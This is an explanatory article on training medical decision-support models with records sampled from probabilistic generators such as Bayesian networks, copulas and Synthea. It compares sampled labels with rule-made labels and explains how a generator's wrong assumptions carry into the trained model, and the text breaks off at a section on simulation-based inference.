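# Training decision-support models on records sampled from probability models: how the generator's assumptions reach the decisions

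## What a generator is and how a model learns from it

A decision-support model is a trained model whose output, usually a probability or a ranking, informs a person's decision. Such a model usually learns from records of real cases. A *record* is one row of data, such as a patient's age, findings and diagnosis. Some models learn wholly or partly from artificial records, and the procedure that produces these records is called a *generator*. A *probabilistic generator* draws values at random from stated probabilities, so the same settings give different records each time it runs.

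Researchers disagree about how good this training method is. Supporters say random sampling gives more varied data than fixed rules and prevents overfitting. Critics say the trained model learns all of the generator's assumptions, including the wrong ones, while others think developers can repair a faulty generator. Most of the published work comes from medicine, so its findings may not apply in a bank or a court.

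### From a record to a piece of advice

A decision-support model can, for example, help nurses with emergency triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation from the United States, describes a tool that reads a record of the patient's age and sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. The tool computes the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent levels. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds and can overrule it.

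The cut-off in such a scheme is a *decision threshold*, the predicted probability above which the user acts. Suppose a hospital sets the threshold for level 2 at a 10% risk of critical care. A patient with a predicted risk of 12% goes ahead of the queue, but may wait if the prediction is 8%. An error of four percentage points changes the advice for this patient but not for one at 60%.

### Why developers make records

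Some diseases are so rare that developers have too few cases to train a model on. Brain abscess, for example, affects fewer than one person in 100,000 a year. Schmidt, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2023) built a generator for it to use in teaching, because medical students rarely meet a patient who has one (*Proposal of a Method for Transferring High-Quality Scientific Literature Data*).

A large collection can also hold very few examples of the outcome that matters. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* explains that models trained on such data tend to predict the majority class too often. If one patient in a hundred has a stroke, a model that always predicts "no stroke" is right 99% of the time but useless, because it misses every stroke.

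Privacy law is another reason to use artificial records. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, health records remain personal data even after a hospital replaces names with codes, and removing enough detail to make them anonymous tends to make them less useful. *A primer on synthetic health data* (Bartell, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) presents artificial records as a possible way round this, but describes their legal status as an open question. Sometimes real records also lack the variables a developer needs. In *DDXPlus*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) wanted to train systems that question patients about their symptoms, but found that public hospital datasets often leave symptoms out, so they generated about 1.3 million artificial patients.

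In *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) sorted 37 clinical studies by their main motive. Twenty-two aimed to enlarge or balance a dataset, ten to share data privately, three to simulate clinical trials and two to reduce bias. Decision support was an intended application in 31 studies. The review left out purely statistical simulations, so its counts give little information about generators that people build by hand.

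### Rules, hand-built generators and fitted generators

A *deterministic rule* always gives the same output for the same input. If the rule is "pneumonia means cough, high fever and breathlessness", every pneumonia record has exactly those findings, and a developer who wants an exception has to write another rule.

A *hand-built generator* replaces the rule with probabilities taken from experts or published figures. Schmidt and colleagues built a very simple one. Their textbook source gives a frequency range for each of eight symptoms of brain abscess; headache, for example, occurs in 49% to 97% of patients. For each artificial case, the program picks a probability from a symptom's range and assigns the symptom with that probability. In one run of 10,000 cases, 7,267 had a headache, close to the range's midpoint of 73%.

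The *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of values in a record, such as each of the 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no symptoms. Two variables have a *dependency* if knowing one changes the probability of the other, as knowing that someone smokes raises the probability of chronic lung disease. The brain abscess generator has no dependencies between symptoms because it draws each one separately. About 73% of its cases have a headache and about 30% have a swollen optic nerve, so about 22% have both (0.73 × 0.30), even if the figure among real patients is different.

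A *fitted generator* gets its probabilities from real records. *Application of Bayesian networks to generate synthetic health data* (2021), for instance, describes a method that learns the links between variables from a real dataset and then uses what it has learned to simulate new patients. A generator can also be partly hand-built and partly fitted. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes a kind of generator in which experts may specify which variables are linked, while the strength of the links comes from real data.

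Most of the studies that Castagno and colleagues reviewed used neural networks, especially generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces records and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. These networks are also fitted generators, but their joint distribution is not written down, so their assumptions are harder to inspect than those of the two older designs described next.

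### How a Bayesian network produces one record

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run between variables without ever forming a loop, together with a probability rule for each variable. The variables whose arrows point at a given variable are its parents. Bauer, Leznik and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Exploration of Synthetic Data Generation*, give the formula that makes the diagram a generator:

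P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The probability of a record is the product of one probability per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. To produce a record, the program first draws values for the variables that have no parents, then draws each remaining variable once its parents' values are known.

*SimSUM* (Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester, 2024) presents a network small enough to follow by hand. Its 16 variables describe a visit to a family doctor for a respiratory complaint. A medical expert drew the arrows and supplied the probabilities. The paper states that its records are not meant for training clinical decision-support systems, but the sampling works the same way in generators built for that purpose.

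Six variables have no parents: asthma, smoking, hay fever, the season, whether the patient is self-employed, and whether the doctor is inclined to prescribe antibiotics. In one example, the program first draws a smoker without asthma or hay fever, in winter, who is not self-employed and whose doctor is reluctant to prescribe. It then draws chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which depends on smoking, and the common cold, which depends on the season. Both are absent. Pneumonia, which depends on asthma, COPD and the season, is present.

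The program generates the symptoms next. Fever has only two parents, pneumonia and cold, so the expert could fill in a table covering every combination. Breathlessness has five parents and therefore 32 combinations, so the network uses a shortcut called noisy-OR. Each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the symptom, and the symptom is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Smoking has a 30% chance of causing breathlessness, pneumonia also 30%, and causes outside the network 5%. This patient's probability of breathlessness is 1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70), or 0.53. The program then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if it is below 0.53.

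After drawing a high fever, the generator might fill in the rest of the record as follows. The probabilities are calculated from the published formulas, and the random numbers are invented.

| Variable | What bears on it in this patient | Probability of "yes" | Random number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | smoking, pneumonia | 0.53 | 0.31 | yes |
| Cough | smoking, pneumonia | 0.94 | 0.62 | yes |
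| Chest pain | cough, pneumonia | 0.47 | 0.88 | no |
| Nasal symptoms | no listed cause present | 0.10 | 0.45 | no |
| Antibiotics | breathlessness, cough, high fever, reluctant doctor | 0.67 | 0.81 | no |

The last variable is the number of days the patient stays at home. For an untreated patient with these symptoms, the network draws this number from a distribution with an average of 9.3 days. That completes one record, and the next run starts with a new patient.

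### How a Gaussian copula produces one record

A Gaussian copula keeps each variable's own distribution and links the variables through a table of correlations instead of arrows, with one correlation for each pair. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (Faul, Spycher and colleagues, 2026) describes how to fit one. The program first estimates each variable's distribution, which can have any shape. It then replaces every value with its position in that distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a blood pressure higher than 90% of the others becomes 0.9. From these positions it estimates how strongly the variables move together, using the correlations of a multivariate normal distribution (the many-variable version of the bell curve). To produce a record, the program draws a set of correlated positions, such as 0.9 for blood pressure and 0.8 for age, and looks up the values at those positions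 in the real data. The program has to convert yes-or-no variables to a continuous scale before fitting and back again afterwards.

### What the model takes from the records

To train a decision-support model on such records, the developer picks one column as the label, say pneumonia, and uses others as inputs. The training procedure adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. For records with identical inputs, the best-fitting prediction is the share with a positive label. If 120 of every 1,000 generated records with cough and high fever have pneumonia, a flexible model trained on enough records will predict a probability of about 12% for that combination. The model predicts the disease from the symptoms, although the generator in *SimSUM* draws the disease first and then the symptoms.

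That backward step depends on the *base rate*, which is how common an outcome is before anything is known about the case. If 20 of every 1,000 patients who visit a family doctor have pneumonia, its base rate there is 2%.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from a glossary by the FDA, the US regulator of medical products, a model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients who receive that prediction have the disease. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, which matters whenever its advice depends on whether a probability crosses a threshold.

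A model *overfits to the sample* when it learns chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data from the same source. If all four left-handed patients in a small dataset happen to have pneumonia, an overfitted model will treat left-handedness as a sign of pneumonia. *Generator mismatch* is a separate failure, in which the generator's joint distribution differs from that of the real cases the model will be used on. For example, pneumonia might affect 10% of the generated patients but 2% of the clinic's.

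Developers can tell whether a mismatch between the generator and reality does harm only by checking the model against real cases. In a *test on real data*, they train the model on synthetic records and measure its performance on real records that they did not use to build the generator or train the model.

### Three uses of synthetic records

Developers may train a model on synthetic records alone. *Learning from the experts* (2018) describes a diagnosis model trained this way. Its training cases came from a simulator built on an expert knowledge base, so none of them could contradict that knowledge base. The simulator picks a disease first, then the patient's demographic details, then predisposing factors, and finally the other findings, from most to least frequent.

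More often they add synthetic records to real ones. One study in the review by Castagno and colleagues began with the records of 1,106 children treated for diarrhoea and generated 8,894 more, for a total of 10,000. This is usually called augmentation, but *Synthetic data in rheumatology* uses that word only for transforming or resampling real records, not for generating new ones from a learned model.

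The holder of real records can also share synthetic ones in their place. Outside researchers can then develop a model without seeing any patient's data, and Bartell and colleagues list prototyping before full access as one use of synthetic data. The holder still has the real records and can check the finished model against them or retrain it on them.

### Where assumptions enter

A generator's assumptions cover which variables exist, how common each value is, how the variables are linked, and how the label is assigned. Fansi Tchango and colleagues document their generator's assumptions unusually fully, and their dataset is still in use. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing several conditions in one patient, draws on a copy with 1,292,579 records.

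The choice of variables limits what a generator can produce. DDXPlus has 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history, all connected with coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. The knowledge base behind it covers 440 diseases, but no generated patient can have any of the other 391. The columns of the source dataset limit a fitted generator in the same way.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues set the frequencies of age and sex from New York State census data and assumed that a quarter of patients had recently travelled. They took disease rates from the medical literature but lowered any rate above 100% a year to 100%, because three common conditions would otherwise have filled more than half of the dataset. They also raised any rate below 10% to 10%, so that rare diseases would appear in reasonable numbers. A fitted generator takes its frequencies from the source records, so they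 reflect the hospitals and years that supplied those records.

Figures for the links between variables are often the hardest to find. The DDXPlus knowledge base did not contain the joint distribution of symptoms within each disease. The team therefore assumed that, among patients of the same age and sex with the same disease, findings are independent unless the knowledge base includes a link between them. Every missing arrow in a Bayesian network is an assumption of this kind. *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a Gaussian copula as assuming that a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation matrix encodes the dependence between variables.

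Labels can come from the same random draws as the rest of the record, as the pneumonia diagnosis does in *SimSUM*. DDXPlus gives each patient a randomly drawn disease and a second label, a ranked list of plausible diagnoses. A commercial rule-based system computed these lists, so each record combines random sampling with deterministic rules. The team discarded any patient whose list did not include the drawn disease.

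## The case for sampling records from probabilities instead of fixed rules

In DDXPlus, each patient has one label that the generator drew at random and another that a rule-based system computed. Supporters of probabilistic generators prefer random draws because real patients with the same findings often fare differently. Two people can arrive at an emergency department with the same age, temperature and complaint, and one goes home that evening while the other ends up in intensive care. The record leaves out most of what separates them, such as how long an infection has been spreading, so the findings determine only how likely each outcome is. The course text *machine learning overview* argues more generally that it makes no sense to build a deterministic model when the inputs do not determine the answer.

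A model trained on labels from a deterministic rule learns to be certain where a doctor would not be.

Sowerby, Ashaolu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Bayesian Network Models for Clinical Decision Support from Rule-Based Logic*, argue for sampling records from probabilities instead of fixed rules in emergency triage. They work on DAISY, a British system in which patients answer questions on a touch screen and measure their own vital signs. DAISY then applies more than 200 rules written by doctors. Doctors can trace each suggestion to a rule, but a rule gives only a yes or no. The rule for meningitis with a body-wide inflammatory response gives a "yes" only if the patient has had no recent injury, finds bright light uncomfortable, and has at least two of three warning signs: an abnormal temperature, fast breathing and a fast pulse. A patient with one warning sign therefore gets the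 same "no" as a patient with none.

To soften this rule, the team built a generator by hand that assigns meningitis to 5% of patients and then draws each patient's findings. Light sensitivity appears in 88% of patients with meningitis and 15% of the others. Pulse rate centres on 120 beats per minute with meningitis and 75 without. The team trained a Bayesian network on 700 of these records. For a patient with light sensitivity, no injury, a high temperature and a fast pulse, the network gives a 76.9% probability of meningitis, which rises to 93.5% if the patient is also breathing fast, whereas the rule answers "yes" in both cases.

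The generator also produces patients whom the rule would miss. In its settings, 88% of patients with meningitis have light sensitivity and 15% have had a recent injury, so about 75% have light sensitivity without injury (0.88 × 0.85). The rule would miss the other quarter whatever their vital signs. Real patients may differ, since the team chose these figures with clinical colleagues instead of measuring them.

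### Fever and low blood pressure

An example with invented numbers shows how false certainty can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a generator gives 30% of patients a fever and, independently, 10% low blood pressure. A fixed rule labels a patient urgent only if both findings are present. A probabilistic version draws the label at random, with a probability that depends on the findings.

| Findings | Patients per 1,000 | Urgent under the rule | Probability of urgency in the probabilistic version | Urgent in the probabilistic version |
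|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 30 | 0.90 | 27 |
| Fever only | 270 | 0 | 0.30 | 81 |
| Low blood pressure only | 70 | 0 | 0.40 | 28 |
| Neither | 630 | 0 | 0.02 | 13 |

If the probabilistic version describes the real patients, the most accurate yes-or-no guess for each row is the more common outcome, which is urgent for patients with both findings and not urgent for everyone else. These guesses would be right for 27 + 189 + 42 + 617 = 875 patients, or 87.5%. No model could do better using only these two findings, because the remaining variation within each row is random.

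A model trained on the rule makes exactly the same guesses, so no model can be more accurate. Its weakness appears when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed urgent case is five times as harmful as a false alarm, which counts as one unit of harm. If a patient's probability of urgency is *p*, the expected harm is 5*p* from waiting and 1 − *p* from acting. Acting is less harmful when 5*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/6 (about 17%). Fever alone (30%) and low blood pressure alone (40%) both exceed this threshold, so either finding justifies action.

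For every 1,000 patients, if the department acts when either finding is present, it will have 234 false alarms and miss about 13 urgent patients. If each missed patient counts as five false alarms, the total is equivalent to about 297 false alarms. If the department acts only when both findings are present, it will have three false alarms but miss about 122 urgent patients, for a total of about 611. The first policy is right for only 75% of patients, compared with 87.5% for the second, but its weighted total is about half as large.

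The rule-trained model cannot be used to find the cheaper policy for the department. It predicts a probability of zero for patients with only fever, only low blood pressure, or neither, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 17%, or even to 1%, does not change the advice for any patient.

### What a perfect score measures

Supporters also object to testing models on rule-labelled data. In the fever example, the rarest of the four combinations makes up 3% of records, so a training set of 200 will almost certainly contain all four. A flexible model that has seen each combination once can reproduce the rule and score 100% on any number of new records labelled by the same rule. That score shows that the model has copied the rule, but gives no information about patients.

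With sampled labels, even 95% accuracy on a large test set would have to be the result of a mistake, such as including a copy of the label among the inputs.

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, use rule-labelled datasets to find out when language models can replace labelled examples. They had language models write programs that draw each patient's features at random and then apply three rules. In a diabetes dataset, a patient is positive if any of these holds:

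- glucose above 120 and body mass index above 30
- age above 50 and a family history of diabetes
- insulin above 150 and physical activity below 100

In these records, every 51-year-old with a family history has diabetes, while a 50-year-old with the same history has it only if another rule applies. The team did not use the rules with its real datasets, because the rules hold only for data generated from them.

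A model still needs enough examples to recover a rule. After seeing 16 labelled rows from these datasets, a model designed for small tables scored about 0.72 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team did not test whether the score approaches 1 with thousands of rows.

A probabilistic generator allows a more demanding test because researchers can calculate the correct probability for each record. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test using *SimSUM*, the simulated family-doctor visits. A language model reads the doctor's note and estimates the probability that the patient has pneumonia or a cold. The researchers calculate the reference probability from the Bayesian network, given the patient's recorded conditions and symptoms. If the network gives 20% and the model answers 60%, the model's estimate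 is wrong even if that patient has pneumonia. With rule-made labels, the reference could only be 0 or 1. The reference probabilities are exact for the network but may not match those of real patients.

### A network trained on 400,000 simulated patients

*Learning from the experts* (Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues, 2018) is an early test of these ideas. The work began with a diagnostic expert system descended from Internist-1, a 1970s program. For every linked finding and disease, physicians had scored how strongly the finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have the finding. The system ranks diseases by a fixed formula, so the same findings always produce the same ranking. The formula adds points for findings that suggest a disease and subtracts points for expected findings that are missing and for important findings that the disease does not explain.

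The team drew its training cases from the frequency scores, using a simulator based on one Parker and Miller published in 1989. The main dataset had 400,000 cases covering 250 common diseases and 3,343 possible findings. The team used about 80% of the cases for training and made sure no test case exactly matched a training case. It compared a neural network with the expert system and with probabilistic inference, which calculates each disease's probability from the frequency scores by assuming that findings are independent of one another among patients with the same disease.

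The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of test cases in which the highest-ranked diagnosis was correct.

| Method | Test cases with laboratory results | Test cases without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Probabilistic inference | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Neural network trained with laboratory results | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Neural network trained without laboratory results | 0.46 | 0.92 |

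Doctors seldom have laboratory results at a first visit. On cases without these results, the network trained for that situation reached an accuracy of 0.92, against 0.82 for probabilistic inference and 0.71 for the expert system. The order was the same in a larger dataset of one million cases and 630 diseases, with accuracies of 0.88, 0.75 and 0.59. Supporters are impressed that a network could learn only from an expert system's knowledge base and still outperform the system.

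The comparison favours the network, however. The main tests used cases from the same simulator that produced the network's roughly 320,000 training examples. The simulator generates cases from the frequency scores and from the tendency of some findings to occur together. The expert system also weighs how strongly each finding suggests a disease, which the simulator does not use. Because the test cases were simulated, the network's 0.92 is not an estimate of its accuracy on real patients.

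The network trained with laboratory results fell from 0.99 to 0.58 when the test cases had none. Laboratory results nearly identify the disease in these records, and the network had learned to depend on them. The expert system fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.71. Random sampling had varied the findings from case to case, but it had not trained the network to work without a whole category of them. Even the network trained without laboratory results did worse than probabilistic inference when given only symptoms, at 0.32 against 0.43.

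Ravuri and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the records. They corrupted between 10% and 50% of the cases by either removing one to five findings at random or adding one to five common ones. The ordinary network remained more accurate than the other two methods, but its accuracy fell as the errors increased. The team then trained another network with two extra common findings in every case. Its accuracy fell less, from 92% without errors to about 86% in the worst setting.

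That is direct evidence that random variation in training can make a model more robust, at least to the same kind of variation. The team left out a harsher test in which any finding could be added, because a serious finding can change the correct diagnosis. For example, a patient with a runny nose who also cannot breathe probably has something worse than a cold. Every method, including the expert system, did badly in a trial run of that test.

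A small trial used hospital records from MIMIC-III, a public collection from intensive care units. The team extracted symptoms and one discharge diagnosis per patient for seven diseases, set aside 10% of these records for testing, and added the rest to the simulated training cases. The network trained on this combined set ranked the right disease first in 63% of the hospital test cases and among its top three in 90%.

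The team suspected that errors in extracting the diagnoses had lowered accuracy. When it repeated the trial with just two diseases that had cleaner records, premature birth and bleeding between the skull and the brain, top-1 accuracy rose to 99%. These two conditions are easy to tell apart, since one affects newborns. In both trials the network had also trained on real records of the diseases it was tested on. The trials show that developers can add hospital cases to simulated ones, but neither measured how well a network trained only on simulated cases would diagnose hospital patients.

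### Synthea combines rules and random draws

Developers do not have to choose between rules and probabilities for the whole record. Synthea, a free program for generating health records, uses both. According to NIH's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, the program simulates each patient from birth until death or the present day. The patient passes through a series of modules, most of which represent a disease and its treatment. A module consists of states, such as the onset of a condition or a medical procedure, and four types of transition connect them:

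- A direct transition always leads to the same next state.
- A distributed transition chooses among several states at random, with a stated probability for each.
- A conditional transition uses a logical rule to choose the next state.
- A complex transition uses a rule to choose a set of probabilities and then draws the next state from them.

In a hypothetical module for chest infections, a conditional transition could send children to a separate branch. A complex transition could then give adult smokers a 20% chance of infection and other adults a 5% chance. A direct transition could take every infected patient to a doctor. The probabilistic fever example works like a complex transition, because the findings determine which row of the table applies and a random draw decides the label.

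This design lets developers use fixed rules where medicine is predictable and probabilities elsewhere. Synthea's figures come from the US census and published statistics on disease prevalence, and its treatments are based on care guidelines. NIH notes that the modules vary in detail. The appendicitis module, the first that developers wrote, is minimal, while the COVID-19 module follows the disease as closely as possible. Rare and complex conditions may have no module.

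Researchers can also derive modules from real data. *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data* (2025) does this for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using records from three German cancer registries. It lists model training as one use for the results but advises caution in drawing medical conclusions from them.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a diagnosis benchmark built with Synthea and covering 40 conditions. Synthea, set to Florida, generated 4,884 patients, of whom 4,518 had at least one usable episode of illness. The researchers published the seeds, the numbers that start the random draws, so that others can generate the same patients. They assigned 3,163 patients to training, 904 to validation and 451 to testing. No patient appears in more than one group, but the same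 Synthea modules produced all of them.

### Simulating the mechanism instead of the data

Some researchers who want varied synthetic data do not trust probabilities estimated from real records. In *Generating synthetic multi-dimensional molecular-mediator time series data*, An and Cockrell (2023) argue that the data should instead come from a simulation of the underlying biology. They want neural networks to forecast the course of a disease from the levels of signalling molecules in a patient's blood over days or weeks.

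The argument starts from a shortage of data. Ten molecules that can each be low, normal or high have 59,049 possible combinations at a single moment, and each further molecule triples that number. No study has enough patients to show how often each combination occurs, and these frequencies change as the illness progresses. A generator fitted to patient data would have to learn from a small, possibly biased sample and could exaggerate the bias. An and Cockrell accept fitted generators for medical images and for some uses of electronic health records, where there may be enough data.

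The proposed alternative is a program that simulates individual cells. Each type of cell follows rules taken from the research literature, and some events happen at random. A table of numbers sets how strongly each molecule affects each rule, and changing the numbers simulates a different kind of patient. Because nobody knows all the biology, these numbers also stand in for genes and processes the program leaves out.

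An and Cockrell try to find the full range of simulation settings consistent with the data, whereas modellers usually look for the settings that best reproduce the average patient. They allow values more extreme than any observed, because a small sample is unlikely to include the most extreme patient possible. They fitted the simulation to 199 trauma patients, 92 of whom had developed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. The simulated molecule levels of patients with and without the syndrome overlapped for much of the time but separated at certain moments, some of them between the times when real blood samples were taken.

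They expect this breadth to reduce overfitting, because a real patient is less likely to differ from every training example when the training data cover a wide range of plausible patients. The variation also makes the simulator's own rules harder to recover. They warn that a neural network could easily reconstruct a fixed set of equations and mislead its developers, as with the perfect score on the fever rule.

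An and Cockrell use "overfitting" mainly to mean failure on patients who differ from the training data, which is closer to generator mismatch than to overfitting to the sample. They did not train a network on the simulated patients, so they measured neither effect. The range of simulated patients also depends on the simulator's rules, which they expect to be wrong in some circumstances. They see an advantage in being able to inspect the rules, because researchers can look for the faulty one when a simulation contradicts new data, whereas a flaw in a fitted generator may stay hidden until the trained network fails in use.

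### Random cases with rule-made labels

A rival approach samples the cases at random but not the labels. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for public legal offices that receive communications from courts. The model takes a document and gives probabilities for the answers to questions such as which unit should handle it and how urgent it is. Labelled documents are scarce and partly confidential, so most of the training data is synthetic.

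The generator first draws a specification at random, including the responsible unit, the type of legal act, the deadline, and whether the court has issued an injunction against the institution. It then applies fixed rules to assign the labels. For example, an injunction means an urgency of at least level 3, and a deadline in hours means level 4. The generator writes the document only after the labels are assigned. The team freezes the rules and attaches a digital fingerprint to each version, so a reviewer can trace any label to its rule and check that the two agree.

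The office's written policy defines urgency, so random labels would be mistakes here. If the generator gave level 2 to one in ten documents with an injunction, those labels would contradict the policy.

The objection about perfect scores is also weaker here, because the model is given the document but not the specification and has to interpret the text correctly before it can apply any rule. The team tested the model on 165 synthetic documents from fictitious organisations that were not in its training data. It found the right unit for 37.6% of them, compared with 15.2% for a keyword search.

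The system can still express doubt about what a document means. For urgency, it calculates a probability for each relevant fact and applies the rule to every combination:

P(level *k*) = the total probability of all combinations of facts that the rule assigns to level *k*

Suppose the model gives a 100% probability that a document calls for an appeal, carries no sanction and allows several weeks to respond, but only a 70% probability of an injunction. The rule assigns level 3 with an injunction and level 2 without one, so the staff see a 70% probability of level 3 and a 30% probability of level 2, even though the rule is deterministic.

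Rule-made labels can make a model overconfident, as supporters of sampling would expect. Developers often adjust a trained model's confidence using a separate set of records. If the model gets all of those records right, the standard adjustment pushes it towards complete certainty. Antunes and colleagues therefore limit the adjustment and state when the data could not determine it. On their synthetic yes-or-no questions, which were almost perfectly predictable, the adjustment increased the average calibration error from 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. They also warn that a rule which does not match the institution's practice will be "applied faithfully and wrongly".

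Rule-made labels are the better choice when a rule defines the answer. Suppose "urgent" in the fever example means that the patient goes straight to a senior doctor under the hospital's protocol, which requires both findings. The rule is then correct by definition, and a couple of hundred records are enough to teach it. Sampled labels would need far more records, because only about 14 patients in 200 have low blood pressure alone, and the share of them labelled urgent could easily come out at 25% or 55% instead of 40%. But if "urgent" means that the patient will need intensive care within a day, no protocol can determine the answer in advance. Sampled labels describe the patients better in that case, provided the generator's probabilities are roughly right.

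## The case that the model learns its generator, right or wrong

Critics of synthetic training data focus on that last condition, that the generator's probabilities are roughly right. They argue that even with unlimited records and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern in them, the model would learn the generator's answers, including the wrong ones.

### What training converges to

Let *p* stand for the probabilities in the generator and *r* for those among real cases. Then p(y | x) is the share of generated records with inputs *x* that have label *y*, and r(y | x) is the corresponding share among real cases.

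Developers usually train such a model by minimising its log loss. For each record, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave that label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.

Suppose that a share *p* of the generated records with certain inputs are urgent, and that the model gives all of them a probability *q* of urgency. Its average loss on these records is

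−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected log loss is smallest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only if *q* equals *p*. A flexible model can match the generator for every combination of inputs, so with unlimited records it learns p(y | x) wherever the generator produces cases, whatever the real distribution *r* is.

On real cases, a model that predicts r(y | x) has the lowest possible average loss. The trained model predicts p(y | x) instead, which costs it

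extra log loss = average over real inputs x of KL(r(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For one set of inputs, it is the average over labels of log(real probability / generator's probability), with each label weighted by its real probability. It is zero if the generator's probabilities match the real ones and positive otherwise.

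In the fever example, the probabilistic generator made 30% of patients with only a fever urgent. If the real figure is 10%, a model that has learned the 30% has an average loss of 0.441 on these patients, while the best possible is 0.325. The difference, 0.116, is the divergence. Ten times as many synthetic records would not remove this excess loss, because they would bring the model's prediction closer to 30%.

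The fixed rule does even worse by this measure. It assigns these patients zero probability of urgency, so the divergence is infinite if even a few of them are urgent. The critics' argument therefore doesn't justify going back to deterministic labels.

The derivation does not cover inputs that the generator never produces. The training loss contains no term for these inputs, so every possible prediction for them fits the training data equally well. If a generator produces no patients older than 80, a model trained on its records has no evidence about a patient of 93. A logistic regression will extend the trend it found among younger patients, whereas a decision tree will repeat its prediction for the oldest group in its training data.

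### Training as inference inside the generator

Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, interpret this kind of training as approximate Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior (the base rate of each answer) and a likelihood (how probable the observed inputs are under each answer). Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each answer given the inputs. A generator that draws a disease and then its symptoms contains both, since the disease rates are the prior and the symptom probabilities are the likelihood.

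If a generator is small, its posterior can be calculated directly with Bayes' rule. Le and colleagues show that a network trained with log loss on generated records approximates this posterior. Apart from a constant, the network's loss equals the average divergence between the generator's posterior and the network's output, so reducing the loss brings the output closer to the posterior. The match is only approximate because the network's size and training time are limited. On this view, the network that Ravuri and colleagues trained on simulated patients is a fast way to approximate the conclusions that follow from the simulator's assumptions.

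A one-dimensional version of an example in the paper shows the effect of a wrong prior. Suppose a generator draws a hidden quantity, such as the true level of a substance in the blood, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, in arbitrary units. It then adds measurement noise with variance 1. Bayes' rule gives

estimate = 2/(2 + 1) × measurement

The estimate is closer to zero than the measurement because, in this generator, a high measurement is usually partly noise.

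Now suppose real patients have levels with mean 8 and variance 1, and one of them has a measurement of 8. The correct estimate is 8, since the measurement matches the average patient. The generator's posterior has a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so its 95% range is about 3.7 to 6.9, which excludes 8.

A perfectly trained network would reproduce this error, and an actual network may do worse. Only about two generated records in a million have a measurement of 8 or more. A training set of 100,000 records probably contains none, so the network's answer may be far from 5.3 as well as from 8. Le and colleagues describe the results of such severe mismatch as "mostly spurious". Training on more synthetic records would bring the answer to 5.3, but the gap between 5.3 and 8 would remain.

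### A network that could read only its generator's images

Le and colleagues also ran an experiment on Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to tell people from programs. They wrote a generator for each of seven styles, which draws the letters, spacing and distortions at random and then produces the image. They trained a separate network for each style. The network for the Wikipedia style gave these results:

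| Test images | Share recognised |
|---|---|
| New images from the training generator | 93.6% |
| Generated images with faint noise added | 24.0% |
| Generated images with the letter spacing changed by one pixel | 65.2% |
| 500 real images from Wikipedia | almost none |

People can barely see the noise or the change in spacing. The network for Facebook's style did no better on real images. It recognised 91.0% of the images from its own generator but almost none of 500 images from Facebook.

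The team then made the generator more flexible by adding random elastic distortions, so that its images varied more than real ones. Networks trained on the new images recognised 81% of the real Wikipedia images and 42% of the real Facebook images. The more flexible generator covered more of what the real images looked like, although neither generator exactly copied either website's own program.

Reading distorted words differs from decision support in that an image almost completely determines its letters. The generator's labels were therefore correct, and the networks failed because they were given inputs unlike those in training. The experiment supports the critics' point about unfamiliar inputs but provides little evidence about wrong probabilities for familiar ones.

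The same mechanism applies to a medical model, which also minimises its loss on generated cases without correction from real ones. The size of the effect may differ greatly, however. An image has thousands of pixels, whereas a generator with a dozen yes-or-no findings can produce every common combination many times. A record with hundreds of laboratory values and vital signs leaves much more room for unfamiliar inputs.

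### What happens when a scientific simulator is wrong

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in simulation-based inference, where they train a network on a simulator's output and then use the network to interpret real observations. One form of generator mismatch, which they call misspecification, occurs when no setting of the simulator reproduces the real process.

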